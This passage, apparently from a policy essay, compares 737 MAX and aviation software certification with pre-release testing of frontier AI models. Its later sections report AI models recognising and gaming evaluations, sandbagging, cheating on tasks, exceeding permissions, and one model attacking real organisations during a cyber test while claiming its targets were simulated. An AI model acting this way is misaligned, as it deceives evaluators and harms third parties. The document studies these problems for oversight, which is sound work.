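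Those figures assumed that only one crew in a hundred would fail to respond correctly, so the case for keeping the aircraft in service depended on a guess about pilots, as the original certification had. By then two Lion Air crews had faced the fault. One had crashed, and the other had survived with help from a third pilot. If half of all crews failed, the same calculation would give about one more expected crash before July. Two flights are very little evidence, and pilots had since received a warning. But even if one crew in ten failed, the chance of another crash would have been about 20%, and the expected harm would have been around $400 million.

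Boeing delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAX aircraft between the two crashes. The FAA's head of aviation safety later told the committee that he was not familiar with the details of the risk estimate, and the agency would not say which senior officials had known about it.

### Concealment, lack of expertise or commercial pressure

The evidence that Boeing concealed important facts is strongest for pilot training. In a January 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, of fraud in 2022. Boeing also withheld the ten-second simulator result, which kept the FAA from questioning the rating the whole design depended on.

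But concealment cannot explain everything, because many people at Boeing did not understand the danger either. The MAX's chief project engineer approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS used one sensor or could activate repeatedly. When an engineer asked in June 2016 what would happen if the sensor was faulty, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. The FAA also let the aircraft keep flying even though it knew by December 2018 how MCAS had contributed to the Lion Air crash.

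The FAA also lacked expertise. Some of the engineers in its Boeing office had little experience, and the agency had very few specialists in how people interact with machines. The international reviewers believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. But recognising the risk of relying on one sensor did not require rare expertise. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer who was also an FAA delegate asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Under Boeing's procedures, delegates were supposed to try to settle such questions inside the company before contacting the FAA. MCAS followed rules that engineers had written, unlike software that learns its behaviour from data, so the agency could have understood it if the right people had seen a full description.

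Commercial pressure explains why nobody at Boeing was keen to do that. The company wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if that training was required. The record of the 2013 discussion mentions the cost of new manuals and training. The joint review found signs that Boeing put undue pressure on its delegates, and in 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG) found that Boeing's delegation system still did not ensure their independence. But Boeing had faced deadlines and competitors with every aircraft it built, and most of those aircraft turned out to be safe.

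Pressure on Boeing and weak FAA oversight explain most of what happened. Boeing had a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change, and the FAA had too few people who knew the design well enough to see that it wasn't minor. Tougher penalties for lying would only partly help, because some of the worst errors were honest mistakes.

### From one extreme towards the other

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and later than any other major aviation authority. It lifted the ban in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and can no longer overpower a pilot who pulls on the column. The FAA also required simulator training, which Boeing had worked hard to avoid.

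In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA must approve each delegate individually. The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical new design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond. The law also set civil penalties for company supervisors who interfere with delegates.

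Two more versions of the aircraft, the small 737-7 and the large 737-10, waited years for certification. The FAA had certified the 737-7 by August 2026, a decade into the effort, according to *Boeing's Smallest 737 Max Variant Finally Achieves FAA Certification After A Decade* (Werner, 2026). The FAA approved the 737-10 on 20 October, after nearly 1,000 test flights. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) describes the 737-10 as the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law.

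Meanwhile the FAA tightened its control of Boeing's factories, then began to loosen it. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737-9 in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. The FAA then capped production at 38 aircraft a month. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors, and the next month raised the cap to 42.

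Returning this authority is less risky than delegating the approval of a system like MCAS. An inspector at the end of a production line compares an aircraft with a design the FAA has already approved, and usually knows what a defect looks like. Because the FAA and Boeing alternate weeks, the agency can also check whether Boeing's inspectors find fewer faults than its own.

### Which delays bought safety

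The grounding exposed a fault that an early return to service would have missed. Before the second crash, Boeing aimed to finish its new software by April 2019, according to Insurance Journal (2020). In June 2019, FAA pilots found in a simulator that a separate computer fault could also push the nose down. Boeing then changed the software so that two flight control computers check each other, and the FAA ran several rounds of tests on how the new design handled failures (FAA, *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline*, 2020).

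More time did not improve every test. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure. Assumptions about that reaction time had already proved wrong in both crashes, and a coached pilot's reaction is weak evidence of how fast a surprised pilot would react.

The wait for the 737-7 and 737-10 is harder to judge, but it did produce safety improvements. The 737-10 has a better system for detecting false angle readings and a way for pilots to silence mistaken stall and overspeed warnings. Boeing also withdrew a request to certify the 737-7 with an engine de-icing system that could overheat and damage the engine's casing, and promised to redesign the system before certification.

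Yet the older MAX models had the same weaknesses and kept carrying passengers throughout. Holding back the 737-10 protected few people directly, since airlines mostly flew other 737s instead. The deadline for changing existing MAX aircraft runs from the 737-10's approval, and Ryan reports that it falls in October 2029. If these changes matter enough to delay a new model, the FAA and Congress could have required them on aircraft already in service without waiting for that model's approval.

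The 2020 law required any aircraft certified after December 2022 to have a modern crew-alerting system, which ranks warnings so that pilots can see what to deal with first. Congress waived this rule for the last two MAX models to avoid a delay, in return for the smaller changes. Boeing had argued that giving them a different cockpit from the other MAX models could confuse pilots who fly both. Families of the victims objected. Boeing's argument has some merit, but it could be made about every new version of an aircraft, so it could justify keeping an old cockpit forever.

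## Machine learning in aircraft: refusal for want of a method

An FAA specialist could have understood MCAS from a full description. Machine-learning software is much harder to understand because developers train it on examples instead of writing its rules, and often they cannot explain why it produces a particular output. Aviation regulators have no generally accepted way to approve such software for systems where its failure could bring down an airliner, so for now those systems mostly do not use it.

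### How regulators approve ordinary flight software

The FAA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Transport Canada rely mainly on the standard DO-178C when they approve software for commercial aircraft, according to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023). DO-178C sorts software into five levels by the worst effect of a failure, from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety.

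Developers must trace every line of code to a requirement, and every requirement to some code (*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, 2023). For example, if a warning must sound when the aircraft is below 1,000 feet with its wheels up, the programmer writes a line that checks both conditions, then records which requirement the line serves.

Tests must then exercise the structure of the code. At level A, they must show that each condition can change the result by itself. Here that takes three tests: low with the wheels up (warning), low with the wheels down (silence) and high with the wheels up (silence). If no test runs a given line, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

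A neural network can pass these structural tests even though they reveal little about it. Its code is a short loop that multiplies numbers by weights, adds the results and typically sets negative sums to zero. The same loop runs for every input, so a few tests cover every line. The network's behaviour depends on weights set during training, and no engineer can trace an individual weight to a requirement. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) concludes that machine learning breaks the links between requirements and implementation. A conventional safety analysis also requires a list of the ways a system could go wrong, which engineers may not be able to produce for a neural network.

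### Why testing cannot fill the gap

Testing the network without examining its code would take too long to show that it meets the limit for catastrophic failures, which is about one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without such a failure. The table gives the same calculation for less serious failures.

| Worst effect of a failure | Software level | Highest allowed rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 computers running nonstop |
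|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342 years |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 12.5 days |

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), makes this argument about software in general. They also examined two ways of avoiding so much testing. One is to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as engineers fix bugs, but they found this still requires far too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write two versions of a program. If each version failed once in about 32,000 hours, and the failures were independent, both would fail together only once in a billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, and proving that two versions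 fail independently would also take an impossible amount of testing.

Nobody has shown by testing that ordinary level A software meets the target either. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that the reliability anyone can scientifically claim for software is fairly modest. Regulators accept ordinary software because of how developers built and checked it, and because software built this way has a good record in service. That evidence is indirect, and tracing code to requirements does not help when the requirement itself is wrong, as it was for MCAS. But a neural network lacks even this evidence, and no feasible amount of testing can replace it.

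### What regulators will consider

EASA has published the most detailed guidance, and it grades AI by how much people leave to the machine. Its first concept paper, in 2021, covered only Level 1, where AI assists people. The second, in March 2024, added Level 2, where a system makes decisions automatically under human oversight. EASA (2026) proposed a third issue in June, covering Level 3, in which people may play no part during the operation. The proposal also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Comments closed on 12 August.

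These papers are non-binding guidance. EASA began the rulemaking in November 2025 with a proposal on AI that assists people or works in a team with them. This was the first of two stages, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The second stage was due in 2026, but EASA mentioned only the first when it described its progress to Asian and Pacific regulators that September.

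EASA has also worked out what might replace tracing code, in a project with the company Daedalean on software that finds runways. The developer would trace the training data to their origins, show that they cover the conditions in which the system will operate, show that training gives repeatable results, and verify the finished network's performance. Like DO-178C, this approach relies partly on checking how developers made the product. It is a sensible substitute, but good data cannot guarantee that the network will behave well in situations that fall between the training examples.

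The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The FAA can assess a fixed system before it flies and assess each update separately. It treats systems that learn in flight as a lower-priority research topic. For fixed systems, it wants companies to start with uses where a failure would do little harm. It thought regulators might agree on methods for high-risk uses between 2027 and 2029.

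The roadmap scheduled policy papers on particular uses for early 2026 but gave no date for general guidance. In late September 2026 the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on any subject. In the meantime, under the roadmap, each applicant is to agree criteria with the agency for its own project.

Both agencies are helping two industry bodies, one American and one European, write a joint standard. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a draft of that standard, covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers may not use it for anything above level C. The drafting committee presents this limit as a precaution against the unknown, but it also fits the table above, since level C is the highest level at which testing alone could plausibly meet the target.

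The committee began work in 2019. After a first ballot in 2025, it had to address about 1,800 comments and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with a report on reinforcement learning to follow in 2027.

### What mathematicians could prove about ACAS Xu

Some researchers hope to replace testing with mathematical proof. Their usual example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Every second it advises the drone to carry on or to turn left or right, gently or sharply. Its designers calculated the best advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, too large for older aircraft computers. Other researchers then trained 45 neural networks, which together take up less than three megabytes, to imitate the table.

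Each network has 300 artificial neurons, each either active or inactive for a given input. That allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to test one by one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a tool that can rule out huge groups of combinations at once. Given a rule about the network's advice, the tool searches for an input that would break it. If it searches every possibility and finds none, it has proved the rule, apart from a small risk of rounding errors.

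The researchers tried ten rules. Six held on every network they checked, including one requiring the drone to turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A seventh held on 41 networks, but the tool ran out of time on the other four, and it also ran out of time on an eighth rule. The last two failed. The researchers judged one failure acceptable, but the other exposed a network that disagreed with the table and needed retraining. Proofs could be slow even for networks this small, and one took 50 hours for a single network.

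Proving all ten rules would still not show that the aircraft avoid each other. That requires following both through a series of turns. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) did this for two simplified systems. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) attempted it for the 45 networks themselves. Bak and Tran made the system's task easy by assuming perfect sensors, instant turns and another aircraft flying straight at a constant speed. They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid so that the number of cases was finite, then worked backwards from every possible collision to see whether the aircraft could have started a safe distance apart.

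Within a minute, Bak and Tran found encounters in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other at the same height, and the original networks failed in the same encounters. In one, the drone was already moving out of the path of a faster aircraft behind it when the network turned it back into that path. They could prove the rounded system safe across all encounters only if the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which is faster than an airliner normally cruises.

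Random testing could easily have missed some of these faults. Developers had originally evaluated the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size in which the two aircraft started at different heights, and found an average of 0.07 collisions per batch. At that rate, about 14 batches in 15 would contain no collisions.

The networks were an early prototype. Bak and Tran did not search the original table for the same faults, so some of the collisions may come from the design of the system and not from the switch to neural networks. One collision happened because a fast aircraft came into range too late for a slow drone to escape, and a longer range might prevent this. Rounding the inputs might make a network easier to certify, because engineers could then check it like a very large table, but its advice would be slightly worse.

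ACAS Xu is also an unusually easy case. Each network takes in five numbers, and engineers can write down much of what good advice looks like. A network that finds runways in camera images takes in far more numbers, and nobody can write a formula for which images contain a runway, so engineers cannot prove that the network identifies them correctly.

### What refusal protects and what it may cost

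Airliners already crash so rarely that a new system can save few passengers but could endanger many. When tests are this weak, that imbalance is a reason to refuse approval. Conventional software can also do many of the same jobs. The main advantage of the ACAS Xu networks was that they were smaller than the lookup table, so using the table instead would take more computer memory but probably wouldn't cause more deaths.

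The argument against refusing these systems is that some of them would prevent crashes. EASA (2026) told the Asian and Pacific regulators that some AI applications make flying safer in ways that conventional methods cannot. EASA has nothing to sell, so its claim carries some weight, but it gave no example or figure. The AIA's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* also predicts safety gains, though the AIA represents American aerospace companies that would profit from approval.

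There is better evidence that the lack of a method keeps products out of aircraft. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) attributes slow adoption largely to lagging regulations and the absence of standard certification policies. The FAA likewise calls uncertainty about acceptable methods a barrier. Neither source shows that the missing products would have saved anyone, and it is hard to see how either could, because a system can't build up a safety record until it is allowed to fly.

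The case against refusal is much stronger for small private aircraft, which in the United States have roughly one fatal accident every 100,000 hours. Suppose a learned system would prevent a tenth of these, or one every million hours. It would do more good than harm if it caused fatal accidents less often than that, and showing this would take three million hours without a failure. Airliners have about one fatal crash every five million hours, assuming an average flight of two hours, so the same test would take 150 million hours. A regulator could therefore reasonably approve a system for private aircraft with a fiftieth of the evidence. Demanding the airliner standard of one failure in a billion hours would mean refusing systems that save many more people than they kill.

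The FAA accepts this principle, which it calls the safety continuum. For small drones, it suggests that level D assurance may be enough even for systems whose failure could lead to loss of control. It also hopes that experience with low-risk uses will show how to approve riskier ones. That experience should train the FAA's staff and help engineers develop better methods. But a good record at level C cannot by itself justify approval at level A, where the permitted failure rate is 10,000 times lower.

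The FAA is also studying whether a simpler program could monitor the network and hand control to a backup when something goes wrong. The regulator could then approve the monitor and the backup under DO-178C without fully understanding the network. The FAA's roadmap asks why a backup that can guarantee safety shouldn't be used all the time. Sometimes the reason is that the backup can't complete the task. In a camera-guided landing, for example, the backup could be to climb away and try again, which is usually safe but never gets the aircraft onto the ground. The monitor is the harder problem, because it has to detect when the network has misidentified something else as a runway.

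## What evaluators can learn about a frontier model before release

A frontier model can be given almost any request, unlike a network that finds runways, so evaluators can test only a small sample of its behaviour before release and have to infer the rest.

### How developers and institutes test a model

Capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests hacking skills with "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also covers simulated attacks with many steps. Evaluators often run such tests on a version of the model without safeguards, because a refusal would hide what the model can do.

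Evaluators test a model's safeguards separately, with specialists looking for a universal jailbreak, a general way of getting past the model's safety rules. The time testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to find one rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

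Evaluators also examine how the model behaves when nobody asks it to do harm. They put it in simulated workplaces and record whether it lies, ignores instructions or exceeds its authority.

Developers run most pre-release evaluations themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, states that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. Outsiders ran additional ones. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked how well the model could do AI research.

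AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. However, it cannot refuse a licence, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it does not aim to impose requirements on developers. AISI's American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In late 2024, the two institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, under voluntary agreements.

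Outside evaluators' access varies greatly. METR had four weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 and could read the model's written reasoning. A year later, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk using only Anthropic's own document. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

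### Abilities that testers fail to bring out

A capability test shows the least a model can do. After release, millions of users try other prompts and tools, and some get more out of the model than the testers did. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed such techniques and found that most improved test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost. An evaluator who takes the test score as the model's limit will therefore tend to make false approvals.

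Evaluators can better estimate how dangerous a model could become by trying to make it dangerous. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained the larger one to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The model still fell short of the company's threshold for extra safeguards. The test was a sensible precaution because OpenAI could never recall the weights after release, but someone with better methods might still make the model more capable.

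A model could also underperform on purpose. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI found that models can do this when a tester tells them to, but had no evidence that they do it spontaneously. That was in January, and models have since become much more capable.

Testers are more likely to miss something when a review is short. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had allowed six months for testing GPT-4 but gave some testers less than a week with a later model, o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

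A short review before a fixed release date makes false approval more likely. Waiting for the testers to finish delays the release, and a few months is a long delay in this industry. Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so a two-month review would have held back Fable 5.1 until its replacement was almost ready.

Rare misconduct is difficult to find even in a long review. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model exceeded its permissions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. By the rule of three, ruling out misconduct at a rate of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 trials without misconduct. Evaluators can run that many short conversations, but a single run of a long task can take hours.

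### Written tests and laboratory work

The biggest fear about AI and biology is that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. In 2025 researchers led by Jasper Götting gave OpenAI's o3 a test of practical virology. It scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen from their own specialities. But someone with good advice may still fail in the laboratory. An uplift trial measures more directly how much a model helps, by comparing people who have one with people who have only the internet.

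OpenAI ran an early study of whether GPT-4 helps people plan how to create a biological threat, and published it in January 2024. Anthropic ran a similar study of Claude Opus 4 before releasing the model in May 2025. Participants in both studies produced only written work. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site had novices work in a real laboratory on harmless tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus. It published the results as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

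| Trial | Participants | Task | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 50 experts and 50 students | Written answers about making a biological threat | With AI, experts scored 0.88 points higher out of 10 and students 0.25 | Neither gain was statistically significant |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 8–10 in each group | A written plan for acquiring a bioweapon | 63% with AI, 25% without | 13 points either way on each score |
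| Active Site, models of mid-2025 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | For a typical task, AI multiplied success by between 0.74 and 2.62 |

The contrast between the last two rows suggests that written tests exaggerate what a novice could do, and so make false rejection more likely, but the evidence is weak. Few people finished the core laboratory tasks, so the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if AI had raised the completion rate from about 7% to about 22%. Participants with AI did better in four of the five individual tasks. A regulator could use the trial to argue either that AI makes no difference or that it more than doubles a novice's chances.

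A larger trial would settle more, but it would take months, and developers would have replaced the tested models by the time it ended. Anthropic now relies on faster exercises with experts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results for Mythos 5.2, which the company released on 9 November. Of the 16 participants who worked on a problem about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have completed it in 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of the 16 who worked on a problem about rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5.

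Those figures are opinions about what would have happened without the model, and the people who had just used it may be poor judges of that. The graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility and found that the model overestimated how novel its ideas were. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second biological threshold, which a model crosses if it can stand in for rare experts in developing new weapons. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic has not explained what higher number would have changed it. Without that number, nobody outside the company can check whether the exercise could have led to a different decision.

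### Tests that a model has outgrown

A test is saturated when models score so well that it can no longer distinguish a capable model from a more capable one. In its September system card, Anthropic describes a test of whether Mythos 5.1, without its safety training, could run an online influence campaign. The model scored in the range the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets.

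Which error a saturated test favours depends on the rule for release. An inconclusive result leads to approval if the rule is to release a model unless the tests show danger, and to refusal if the rule is to withhold it until the tests rule danger out.

Anthropic has the same difficulty in measuring how much its models speed up AI research. Its August 2026 risk assessment rated this risk low, according to a news report carried by Webull, but with less confidence than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Anthropic did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. A few months later, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as having crossed its threshold for this risk. Better tests might narrow METR's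 range, but someone would still have to decide how to treat a model that might have crossed the threshold.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate a randomly chosen test example as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In the terms used for licensing, Gemini's score corresponds to a discriminating power of about 1.3, which is higher than that of some tests used to evaluate the model.

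Models have since become more likely to suspect that they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in one of AISI's pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of its own conduct, in 96% of runs. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, repeats the figure in its account of AISI's findings.

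Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than only considering it, by examining the model's internal activity during automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 audits scored 6 or more out of 10, meaning that awareness of a test appeared to influence something the model chose to do. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. cheema points out that Anthropic did not estimate whether this influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

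In the worst case, a model would behave perfectly whenever it suspected a test and otherwise misbehave as often as it does in real use. If such a model suspected a test in 43% of runs, the measured rate of misconduct would be a little over half the true rate. If it suspected a test in 96% of runs, the measured rate would be one twenty-fifth of the true rate. Neither figure shows that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, but a regulator would need to know how far it does before trusting a test that finds no misconduct.

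Small experiments suggest that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, and sometimes added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. An evaluator who used only the labelled version would have found a gap of 46 percentage points between the two models, twice the 23-point gap without the label. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

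Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work (*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, 2026). All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for models that most often misidentified the test's purpose. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed its results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was right and in the other if it was wrong. This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line told the model what the benchmark measured.

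Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes false approval more likely if the model correctly predicts what its examiners want, and false rejection more likely if it predicts wrongly. As models get better at predicting this, false approval should become the greater danger.

### The Mythos 5 incident and Anthropic's risk report

An incident in July 2026 showed that even bad behaviour in a test can be hard to interpret. AISI had given Anthropic's Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge with internet access, because a real attacker would have it. Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the underlying rate could be from about 11% to 35%.

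One possible defence is that the model thought the people were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI, 2026) found that, in replications of the test, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because an evaluator who accepted the excuse could dismiss almost any bad result.

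According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models' awareness of being tested. The test result fits both explanations, which have very different implications for release.

The incident also made realistic testing harder. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, and by October it had added live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. These are reasonable precautions, but testing a model without internet access is less like the way an attacker would use it.

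Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The September system card attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The *Risk Report* acknowledges that evaluation awareness might be more common, and models better at acting covertly, than Anthropic believed, and that dangerous traits could appear suddenly as models grow. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees, but describes the process behind these ratings as gathering a lot of data and then going by feel.

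### Extra safeguards when nobody could rule out danger

Anthropic and OpenAI handled similar uncertainty more cautiously in 2025. For its trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic decided that the model would add little risk if it raised participants' scores less than 2.8-fold, and significant risk if it raised them at least fivefold. The measured increase was about 2.5-fold. But moving each group's score by its 13-point margin gives an increase anywhere from 1.3-fold to 6.3-fold, so the trial could not rule out either little or significant added risk. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. It said it had not established that the model needed them but could no longer clearly rule this out.

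OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability was that a system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent met this threshold, but it applied the safeguards for that level anyway. In Neyman's terms, both companies had taken as their starting hypothesis that the system was dangerous, and would need evidence to reject it.

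This did not lead the companies to withhold every model, because they could release a model with safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers about biological weapons. In an earlier experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, similar classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, while increasing refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points.

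The example of 1,000 applicants shows why this option is attractive when tests are weak. With a cost ratio of 50 and a weak test, the evaluator's best policy was to refuse nearly every applicant, which produced a loss of 942 units. If every applicant instead went on sale with safeguards that prevented four-fifths of the harm from dangerous products and blocked 0.4% of the benefit from safe ones, the loss would fall to about 504 units. A strong test would reduce the loss further, but evaluators may not have one.

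Anthropic accepts in its system card for Fable 5.1 that the model's cyber classifiers will block some harmless requests, because the company wanted a wider safety margin for a more capable model. These are false rejections of particular uses, and they mostly affect people such as security researchers and biologists. When the US government shut down Fable 5 in June 2026, there was also a dispute over whether that model's safeguards were strong enough.

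The protection also has to be switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that some contractor chats lacked these classifiers from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with them, until April 2026. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the risk was probably limited, but Anthropic had justified releasing the models partly by these safeguards.

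### Looking inside the model

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could help evaluators detect flaws that are not apparent from its answers. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it (Samuel Marks and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model as an ordinary customer would, failed. The successful teams relied on the training data as well as on interpretability, and evaluators cannot infer from four teams and one planted objective how often such audits would find a flaw that arose by accident.

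The same interpretability methods can measure the effect of evaluation awareness. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test and found that the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some scenarios. cheema finds this measurement missing for Mythos 5.2. Interpretability does not remove the problem of evaluation awareness, because researchers may suppress only part of what the model uses to recognise a test, or disturb something else as well.

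### Outsiders with more access

Outside reviewers have already found weaknesses that a developer's own assessment missed. In a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed with much of the company's case but doubted that the company's alignment assessment was sensitive enough. The model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught, and suspected that there was more.

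In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees', and compared these evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. These terms are much better than those for METR's review of the August report. An embedded evaluator can see incidents, failed tests and internal disagreements that a finished document leaves out, and can follow a model throughout its development instead of waiting for the final weeks.

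The 737 MAX is a reason for caution here, because one of Boeing's delegates raised the right question about MCAS but the FAA did not hear of it. METR's staff don't work for Anthropic and can publish, which should help. But Anthropic chose them and could presumably end the arrangement. A regulator who relied on them would need a way to hear their doubts before release.

### Written safety cases

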